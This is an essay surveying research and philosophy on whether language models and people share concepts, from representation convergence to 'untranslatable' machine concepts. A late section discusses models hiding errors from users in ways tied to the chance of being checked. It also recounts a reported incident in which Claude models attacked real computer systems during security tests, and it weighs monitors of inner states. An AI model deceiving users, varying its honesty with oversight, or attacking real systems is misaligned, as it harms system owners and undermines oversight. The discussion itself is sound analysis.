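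Some researchers treat disagreement between a model's answers and its judgements as a fault to train away. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent if it generates only answers that it would also judge valid, and predicts that greater consistency will improve accuracy. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1's editing errors show.

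*The Grounding Gap* (2026) took experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 models. The models mentioned inner states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and this gap did not shrink with model size. Yet models did reasonably well at rating concepts by category, and two of them had internal features for those categories. The information therefore seems to be present in the models but not to affect what they list. A gap that persists in larger models is a better candidate for a difference of kind than one that closes, but this one may simply arise because people listing what "freedom" involves can draw on how it has felt to be free, while a model has only what people have written about it.

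## Whether separately trained systems converge on the same concepts

Researchers have measured which things a network treats as similar. The results partly match across networks with different designs and training data, and they partly match people's judgments too, even though AI systems' mistakes make them look foreign. The match between networks seems to get closer as they improve. If that continues, alien understanding might turn out to be limited to weak systems.

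### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained for different purposes on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a lemon and the sentence "a lemon on a plate" are like two shadows of the same object. A network that learns enough from either images or text should represent the lemon in much the same way.

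They give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations will work as the number of tasks grows. A network that only has to separate fruit from vehicles could represent them in countless ways, but most of those would fail if it also had to tell ripe fruit from unripe and estimate its weight. Second, larger networks can represent more possible solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one, assuming there is a single best one. Third, training favours simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to use its extra capacity on a needlessly complex one.

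Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by predicting which items *a* and *b* occur together. In the best such network, the similarity between the two items is, apart from a constant,

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose lemons and limes each appear in 1 per cent of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01 per cent. If they actually appear together in 0.2 per cent, that is 20 times as often, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 3. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, the descriptions occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

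The real world doesn't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues found that language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were more detailed, as the argument predicts.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' inner states are hard to compare directly, since the lists of numbers may differ in length and the entries have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network places close together. Imagine that a vision model receives photographs of five items and a language model receives their names:

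| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Lime | No |
| Lime | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Racket | No |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |

The two models have the same nearest neighbour for three of the five items, a score of 0.6. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score about 0.25. With more items, researchers take the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in both models and calculate the share that the models have in common. For *n* items, unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average.

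Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the score only reached 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. That is far above the chance level of about 0.01 but still far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

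They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. Strong models may still differ in some respects, since the metamers described earlier suggest that networks can ignore quite different details of an image.

### Allowing for the size of the models

Larger models can also look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. First, CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, gives even unrelated models a positive score, and this score rises as the models' lists of numbers get longer relative to the number of items tested. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers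 each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 50 layers each allow 2,500, so the deeper pair has more chances to match closely by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random one, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the score *τ* that shuffled data exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. A real score *s* then becomes

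(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if *τ* is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Two models could both have lime nearest to lemon and racket nearest to tennis ball, even if one puts the fruit close to the tennis equipment and the other puts it far away. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after the pupil of Plato who wrote about relations between things.

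The correction damages the original paper less than one might expect, because Huh and colleagues based their main results on shared neighbours. They found only a weak trend with CKA, which compares similarities across all pairs of items, and argued that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That argument is reasonable for recognising objects, but understanding a subject also involves relating distant parts of it, and the evidence that models converge on those relations is now weak.

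### Choosing the odd one out

To compare networks with people, researchers often show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a large collection of such choices, covering 1,854 objects. Whether two objects seem to belong together depends on the third. In the paper's example, tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), people disagree so often that even a perfect model could predict only about 67 per cent of individual choices, compared with 33 per cent by guessing.

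A program uses millions of choices to work out a short list of scores for each object, one for each dimension, such as "food" or "round". It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding the products. Suppose a lemon scores 2 for "food" and 1 for "round", an orange 2 and 2, and a tennis ball 0 and 2. The lemon and orange then have a similarity of 6, the orange and ball 4, and the lemon and ball 2, so the ball is the odd one out.

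For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements from language models and multimodal models, which also process images. The judgements yielded 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements, and the dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as "not identical" to human ones. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than the language models' choices were.

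An earlier analysis of 4.7 million human judgements also found 66 dimensions, but this match means little because the number depends partly on the fitting method. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied a different method to human judgements of the same objects and found 68.

Mahner and colleagues looked more closely at where people and machines differ. For 20 million sets of three photographs, they used the internal state of VGG-16, a vision network from 2014, to calculate which photograph was the odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from these choices. Overall, the network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55, and the best-matching dimensions reached 0.80.

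The dimensions differed in content, though. Most human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while many of the network's concerned how it looks, or a mixture of both. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was high for some cages and pieces of mesh, and low for some animals.

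The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, the person and the network chose the same object because of different dimensions. For example, a person might reject the tennis ball because it isn't food and a network because it is fuzzy, so they would disagree about a fuzzy peach.

VGG-16 never learned to choose the odd one out, so the researchers calculated its choices from its inner state. They also removed dimensions from their own fitted scores rather than from the network. The experiment therefore compares what the two systems treat as similar, but does not show how the network uses those similarities when it classifies a photograph.

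### Do models compress categories too much?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used classic psychology experiments to compare people with more than 40 language models. The experiments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and included ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A program grouped the items by how close their representations were in each model. The groups' agreement with human categories scored about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

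The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect a model's representation of "bird" to be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, but BERT, which is much smaller than most of the others, reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues also measured how well each set of categories balances brevity against detail. They add two quantities. The first is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is:

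log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) × Σ *n*_c log₂ *n*_c

where *n* is the number of items and *n*_c the number in category *c*. If the five items in the table above form one category, this is zero. If they form two, three fruits and two pieces of tennis equipment, it is 0.97 bits, and if each has its own category, 2.32 bits. The second quantity is the spread within categories, measured as the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category. Few large categories keep the first quantity low but raise the second.

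The models' groups always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose fine distinctions, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning. On Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is compression, the lower totals might even count in the models' favour, but they had no clear relation to the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

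The comparison also favours the models. The grouping program, *k*-means, is designed to minimise the spread within groups, and the researchers measured that spread with the model's own distances. The human categories were not fitted to those distances, so they were almost bound to score worse. A fairer test would also measure the spread with distances taken from human judgements. The typicality result does not have this problem, but it compares single words by their closeness inside the network, and a model might still correctly rank birds by typicality when asked.

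### A workspace for reportable thoughts

The studies of similarity compare what systems represent, while a more recent finding concerns how a language model organises its representations. According to global workspace theory, the human brain has many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously, and a small amount of information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to all of them. Dehaene, who also proposed the two systems for human arithmetic, developed a leading version with Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux.

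Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal state would affect the words the model produces now and later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction for each word in the vocabulary, representing a readiness to produce that word when the context makes it relevant. The J-space is their name for the set of states that combine a few of these directions.

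When asked to count to five and introspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. But the directions for "halfway" and "done" became active as it did so, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. Other examples included a bug in code the model was reading.

The method selects for states that the model can put into words, so we would expect the J-space to be reportable. Its other workspace properties are more interesting. The model can bring a concept into the J-space on instruction and use the same concept for different tasks, and most of the model's features lie outside it. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex inner reasoning.

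A training experiment also bears on the gap between defining a concept and applying it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. At least in this case, what the model was ready to say also influenced what it did. By contrast, when Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1 but had actually used a different method. People can also report some of their own processes, such as the steps of a plan, but not others, such as how they recognise a face.

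Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the likeness has limits. In the brain, the workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, whereas in a language model information passes through the layers in one direction for each token. The model has no clearly separate input processes, and it is uncertain whether concepts compete to enter the workspace as sharply as they seem to in the brain. Their tool also misses concepts that take more than one token to express. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

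Outside checks are at an early stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic invited a commentary from the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the work, but it means they were not entirely outside reviewers.

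### A shared world or shared text

Two explanations could account for these similarities. One is that people and machines learn about the same world, which has a structure that any good learner will find. The other is that machines learn from what people write and copy human categories from it.

Colour provides some of the best evidence that systems converge because they learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues counted which colours occur near each other in small photographs, without using any text. The counts produced roughly the same arrangement of colours that people perceive, and so did language models' representations of 20 colour words. Some of the vision models that agreed with language models had also learned from images without labels or captions. But people still influence the photographs, because they choose what to photograph and design cameras to record the colours that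 human eyes distinguish. A camera designed to record the colours that birds distinguish might give a different arrangement.

Other results suggest that text explains much of the convergence. In Shani's experiment, Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple systems from the 2010s that learn from which words appear together, matched human categories about as well as many modern language models. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. The models matched people only on features that do not depend on the senses or on movement. One would expect this if the models learned their concepts from writing, which describes a lemon's uses better than its smell.

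Both explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different predictions about future systems. If the shared world matters most, a network trained on radio signals or protein sequences should also come to resemble the others as it improves. The resemblance should weaken on subjects that human text doesn't cover if that text is the main cause. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge. They also suggest that researchers prefer designs that behave like people, which would produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

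Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could arrive at the same distinction even though people have no concept for it, so convergence between models does not imply convergence with people.

### The same map used differently

A person and a model might agree completely on which things are similar and still understand them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of similarity cannot determine what a state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state becomes active for horses and also for cows on a dark night, it could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. Deciding between these requires looking at what the system uses the state for, and the paper suggests that future versions of the hypothesis may need a task-based analysis.

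The taxi network trained on random walks has most of Manhattan's streets right, but it groups intersections by their legal turns, so an intersection's nearest neighbours in the network would differ from those a pedestrian would choose. A low score for shared neighbours would hide how much of the street map they share. Similarity judgements can also match when the reasons behind them differ, as when the person and the vision network picked the same odd one out.

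It also matters whether a system relates concepts in the same way across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) asked people and GPT-3 which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Word similarities inferred from the model's choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in those inferred from people's choices. But the similarities inferred from people's answers stayed much the same whether they made such choices, rated pairs or listed features, while those inferred from the model's answers varied with the task. GPT-3 is an old model, so newer ones may be more consistent.

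Some experiments test whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers have joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with only a simple conversion in between, and the combined network still performed well. Others have fed a vision model's output into a language model in the same way and obtained good image captions. The second network can evidently use what the first one represents, which is better evidence than a similarity score that the two share a kind of understanding. This method can compare only machines, because researchers cannot join a network to part of a brain in this way.

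Researchers could include people in the comparison by testing inferences. In 1975, the psychologist Lance Rips found that people expect a disease to spread more readily to other birds from a typical bird, such as a robin, than from an atypical one. Researchers could tell a model that robins have some unfamiliar property and see whether it extends the property to sparrows more readily than to penguins. If it did so across many categories, and changing its representation of "robin" altered the inference as expected, the model would be using its map much as people do. If it had the same map as people but drew different inferences, someone who used the map to predict the model's answers would often be wrong.

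## Concepts that might have no human translation

Researchers can compare a model's concept of a robin with a person's because both have one. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models also draw and use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call an inner state that carries such a distinction a xeno-representation, after the Greek word for "foreign".

To count as a xeno-representation, a concept would have to resist explanation even after people had studied it carefully. Lacking a word for it would not be enough. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can easily see the difference. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas wouldn't qualify either, since anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand a mermaid.

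### Finding a state without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it, though the two usually go together. Researchers have located a representation when they can say how to find it, measure when it is active, and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it when they can explain, in terms people understand, what distinction it encodes. A xeno-representation is a state that researchers could locate but not interpret.

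One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a feature that activates on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that ends on an unexpected chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might describe all four as overturned expectations, but the feature might follow a more specific pattern and stay inactive for many other overturned expectations. Researchers could then list the cases and measure the feature's effects without being able to say what the cases have in common.

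A candidate for a concept with no human translation has to meet three conditions. Researchers must be able to find it reliably across a defined range of contexts. Interventions on it must change the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to label it must give weak or inconsistent results while the state itself stays stable. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend comparing each intervention with a random change of the same size, and checking whether any effect holds on data not used to discover it.

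The labelling condition is the hardest to apply, because a label can fail for ordinary reasons, such as nobody having thought of the right one yet. If someone had studied Nanda's small addition network without thinking of trigonometry, they would have found stable inner activity that strongly affected the answers but that they could not name. "Position on a circle" turned out to describe it well.

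A state can also resist labels because it mixes familiar features. Suppose a network has one direction *u* for Paris and another, *v*, for plural nouns, both of length one and at right angles. A researcher who happens to pick the direction halfway between them will measure

*x* · (*u* + *v*)/√2 = (*x* · *u* + *x* · *v*)/√2

The value of this combination will be high for many texts about Paris and many texts with plural nouns, and removing it will damage the network's handling of both. It could meet all three conditions even though humans already understand both concepts. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that later parts of the network respond to the combination as a unit.

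The paper proposes a research programme but gives no confirmed example of a concept without a human translation. All its candidates are hypothetical, and according to the paper, one of them, a state that makes distant tokens share a spelling feature, can be described completely in human terms. Among real cases, the hidden image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied probably come closest, though some may be parts of familiar things and others may be artefacts.

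### Why the search keeps finding familiar concepts

Researchers have found features for sentiment, truth, grammatical number, places and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues think this should surprise us, given how many ways a network could organise its inner states. They compare it to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe.

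Some argue that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's inner state. To train a probe for truth, researchers need statements already labelled true or false. To find a direction in the network's inner state that corresponds to a personality trait, they describe the trait and collect texts with and without it. Neither method can find a distinction researchers did not have in mind.

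Other methods start without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. But researchers often judge its output by whether people can name the features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method also assumes features are rarely active and lie along straight lines. It may therefore miss a concept that the network stores in another way.

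The long list of familiar features is therefore weak evidence that networks contain nothing else, but it isn't evidence that they contain unfamiliar ones either. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, there is good reason to expect networks trained on human text to pick up human categories.

A better test would measure how much of a network's activity familiar concepts fail to describe. The natural language autoencoder, a tool the paper describes, could help. It turns an inner state into a description in ordinary words, then tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Whatever it fails to rebuild might be noise, detail that would not fit into a short text, or a distinction that words do not capture. Longer descriptions should recover the missing detail. If something was still lost however long the descriptions became, and it affected what the model did, it would be worth searching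 there for xeno-representations.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network contains more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. They treat a property as any set of inner states, such as all the states where the refusal feature is above 3. Most sets have no description that neat.

Every description, in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One could arrange all such strings in a single endless list, with shorter strings first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Sets that can be listed this way are called countable.

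If there are infinitely many states, no list can contain every property, as Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows. Given any list of properties *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, we can choose a different state *z*⁽ⁿ⁾ for each *P*ₙ and define a new property that includes *z*⁽ⁿ⁾ exactly if *P*ₙ does not. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so the list was incomplete. Since the describable properties do fit on a list, some properties have no description.

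The mathematics is sound, but we can infer very little from it about what models represent. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of these sets are arbitrary collections of states, which no model tracks or uses. They also grant that a real network stores its numbers with limited precision and so has finitely many states. With *N* states there are 2^*N* properties, and a long enough list could describe each one.

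An inner state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^65,536 possible values. Describing an arbitrary property of that state would take a list with a yes or no for each value, far more than the universe could store. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the gap between the distinctions that are possible and those that can be described becomes one of complexity.

A network could not use a property that is too complex for any feasible description. Any distinction it computes depends on its parameters and the rules for running it, which fit in a computer file. That file is a finite description, although no person could take it in. A network might still use distinctions whose shortest descriptions are too long for people to understand.

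The same argument applies to brains. If we represent nerve cell activity with real numbers, a brain also has more possible properties than anyone could describe. Few would conclude from this alone that other people have untranslatable concepts. The counting argument allows for xeno-representations, but it is no reason to expect them more in a language model than in a person.

### Davidson's argument about untranslatable schemes

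Donald Davidson questioned whether anyone could have good reason to believe in concepts that cannot be translated. His article *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) attacked the popular idea that different cultures or scientific eras might see the world through entirely different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He assumed that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only if speakers of one language cannot translate the other.

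People who believe in different conceptual schemes usually say that a scheme organises the world or fits experience. Davidson replied that nobody can organise a cupboard itself, only the things in it. To say that two schemes organise the world differently, we need to pick out things that both organise, so they already share some concepts. As for fitting experience, he argued that a scheme that fits all possible evidence is simply true.

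An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson doubted that we can make sense of this, because we explain truth in another language with statements such as

"Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The second half of this statement is a translation of the German sentence. If no translation is possible, we cannot say what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true, and we have no reason to call them a conceptual scheme.

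Davidson treated partial failures of translation separately. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a slightly different place. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can only decide by assuming that your friend is right about most other things. Davidson thought no evidence could force you to say that a difference lies in someone's concepts rather than their beliefs.

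### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson that what exists does not depend on what we can think about. If everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, no one could understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but the equations would still be true. A philosopher among these people who argued, as Davidson did, that there is nothing beyond what they could express would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why there could not be beings who understand things we cannot, just as we understand things these people could not.

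Nagel's example shows that concepts could exist that we can never understand, but it does less to show how we could recognise one, which researchers studying a network need to know. Suppose we extend the example so that adults visit this world of nine-year-olds, talk with them about food and weather, and use pages of strange symbols to build radios. The children would have good reason to think the symbols meant something, even though they could never understand them.

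A defender of Davidson could answer that the children can see this only because they already understand so much else that the adults say and do. That seems right, but it makes his argument less of an obstacle in the case of language models, because we can interpret most of what they write and so don't have to recognise a wholly foreign mind. The remaining question is whether a few untranslatable distinctions could exist among many familiar ones. For that case, Davidson argued only that we cannot cleanly separate strange concepts from strange beliefs.

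### What interventions add to translation

Davidson's interpreter can use only a speaker's words, actions and surroundings. Researchers can also read and change a network's internal state, which might give them evidence of a concept before they can translate it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, hold that a state in a network is a representation only if it carries information, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent, so that the network treats something as present when it is not. Researchers can test the first two conditions without knowing what the state means.

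Misrepresentation is harder to test. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi network's record of its position, they could call the resulting turn a mistake because they had a map of Manhattan. Suppose the imaginary feature for promises, cadences and legal exceptions also responds to a new piece of music. Someone who does not know what the feature is for has no obvious way to tell whether it has detected another case or misfired.

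If the feature usually improves the model's predictions but worsens them for this piece, researchers have some reason to call the response an error. After many such cases, they might be able to say when the feature is right and when it is wrong without being able to say what it represents. They would then have more than the bare correlations that Davidson's argument could dismiss.

It would still not fully answer him, because the feature might stand for either an unfamiliar concept or "overturned expectation" in a model with odd views about what people expect. Researchers may be able to narrow the choice by changing the odd views separately, for example by giving the model better information about music. If the feature then behaves like the familiar concept, the odd views are the better explanation. If the unusual grouping stays the same whatever the model learns about each case, an unfamiliar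 concept becomes more plausible.

### Contents that do not match ours

Some philosophers of language think that AI could in practice have concepts humans can't translate. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes an imaginary community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic records, and picks out a cause. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The cause might be an unknown disease, which people could name. But it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so much that people would struggle to work out what sort of thing it was.

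They add that familiar words in an AI system's output may not have their usual meaning. If a bank's system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output does not necessarily mean that Lucie is high risk. That depends on the facts that give the system's words their meaning, which may differ from the facts that give our words theirs.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why Davidson's method of interpretation might fail. We might recognise that a system intelligently sorts things into categories and still find that none of our categories match. Or the method might not apply, because it interprets speakers by their beliefs and desires, and an AI system might have neither. But a system without beliefs or desires might not mean anything. They illustrate this problem with a man who claims that his pet rock is saying it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no intentions and follows no conventions,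 he replies that rocks get their meanings in another way, from the position of their quartz crystals.

They exclude the rock by asking what contents are for. Among people, contents help us explain actions and judge whether someone's reasoning is good. Contents could play a similar role in a system that guides an economy, because we can judge how well its inner states help it find opportunities. They have no such role in the rock. This answer fits well with using interventions, which can show what an inner state does for a system even if nobody can translate it.

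People could still communicate with such a system, at least roughly, by matching its contents to the nearest human ones. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two differ in meaning, but someone who takes the first as the second will usually respond sensibly. People could also try to learn the foreign concept. They could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. The word would be easy to define, but they would learn no more from it than from the light. To acquire the concept, they would need to use "gloobish" for the property itself, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what this would take.

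### Languages built from other parts

The unknown cause of early death is still a category, and the word for it would be an ordinary predicate like "red" or "contagious". In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund reserves "alien" for a greater difference. He compares such categories with Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue if not. A language full of such words might be very hard to learn, but its sentences would work like ours.

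Eklund is interested in languages whose sentences contain nothing like nouns, verbs or adjectives, and in languages that describe the world without sentences that are true or false. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he mentions a language that Jorge Luis Borges invented for a story. It has no nouns, so "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". He considers even this language too familiar, because it has verbs.

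In *Alien Structure*, Eklund (2024) argues that alien languages are possible and that reality may have a structure that only such a language could describe well. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main argument is "Why not?" He thinks it would be a miracle if the human languages we know included every possible kind of language.

This is a reasonable argument for a bare possibility, but particular examples are harder to defend. Someone could invent a language in which "mortal senile wise" is a complete sentence. If it meant that something is mortal, senile and wise, only its form would be strange. Eklund therefore asks whether the symbols of a supposed alien language represent anything, and whether the language differs from ours in more than appearance.

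Eklund considers how a language model might produce the reverse case, English sentences with an alien structure underneath. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky believe that people learn grammar partly through inborn abilities specific to language. Neural networks learn it with general methods, so their sentences could conceivably have a different structure even when the words are the same. Eklund calls this speculation and admits that it faces many problems. One is that a general learner could still acquire the ordinary structure.

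He thinks AI systems are more likely to depart from human structure in a language of their own. Pierucci and colleagues cite some evidence of this. Kottur and colleagues found that artificial agents trained on a shared task could develop codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. When Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that used human language and trained them further on their success at a task, the agents' language drifted away from ordinary usage. But a code that is hard to interpret can still express familiar concepts, as a cipher does.

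### Could people learn every concept a model uses?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate concepts that people lack from concepts that people could never have. A student who has not studied calculus lacks the concept of a derivative but can learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" only for machine concepts that people could not understand even with the help of any explanation or tool. Pierucci's term "xeno-representation" is looser, because it applies to a representation that has no adequate human concept now, even if it might gain one later.

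Researchers who try to explain networks to people assume that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "no alien concepts" conjecture and restate it as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of complexity, and in its weak form that they can understand most of it. If even the weak form is false, attempts to explain networks may fail however good the methods become.

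They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the class of complexity undefined, so nobody can test the strong form yet. They motivate the principle by analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are similarly universal and, with enough time, notes and good explanations, can understand anything that another mind of that class understands.

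The analogy has a gap because being able to compute everything does not imply being able to understand everything. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a language model's computation and still not understand it, like the person in Searle's Chinese Room. The optimist also needs to explain why Nagel's nine-year-olds fall short of universality while ordinary adults do not. One possible answer is that adults can invent new concepts and teach them to each other without any known limit, as they did with calculus. This record gives optimism some support, but only for concepts that people have managed to find.

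Even a concept that people can understand may not be worth learning. If a specialist needed ten years to follow an explanation of a concept, the concept would not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but the explanation would not help a doctor who had to decide that afternoon whether to trust a diagnosis.

### When a label misses the cause

AI safety testers look for behaviour they can name, such as deception, flattery or attempts to avoid being switched off. Pierucci and colleagues regard these names as indispensable, but warn that a name can describe what a system does without identifying the inner state behind it. A model that hides an error from its user has behaved deceptively, but the cause might be a state that tracks what the user believes, one that tracks whether anyone is likely to check the work, or one that combines information about oversight, unfinished tasks and available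 tools in a way that has no counterpart in human psychology.

If a model's deception depends on the chance of being checked, more frequent checks should make it honest. If it depends on what the user believes, the model might respond to more checks by hiding its errors better. A test that records only how often the model deceives people cannot distinguish these causes. Both can be described in ordinary language, so a label can miss the cause even if models have no untranslatable concepts.

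A real case shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks, which weakens the natural interpretation that Claude attacked because it believed the targets were not real. Anthropic revised its interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

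Developers might be able to monitor and restrain a model's inner states before anyone can interpret them. If a state regularly became active before a model broke its instructions, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that state appeared, even if nobody knew what it meant. The alarm would be useful in situations similar to those where researchers had studied the state. It would be less reliable in new situations, because researchers who didn't know what the state tracks couldn't tell whether it should still predict trouble.

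## Proposals for naming what language models have

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several names for what language models have, including "instrumental knowledge" and "polyphonic understanding". The choice matters in practice because the proposals differ on how far users can generalise from a model's success on one task.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. People also have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge, which depends on structured inner models of the world. A language model has worldly knowledge only to the extent that it recovers such models while learning its task. Yildirim and Paul expect a trade-off here, since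 a world model uses resources and is worth having only if it helps enough with the task.

The taxi networks fit this description well. All three had instrumental knowledge of Manhattan, but only the one trained on random walks, which recovered most of the street map, would also have some worldly knowledge. On this proposal, there are two kinds of knowledge, but a model can have more or less worldly knowledge. Users should trust instrumental knowledge only on tasks close to those in training.

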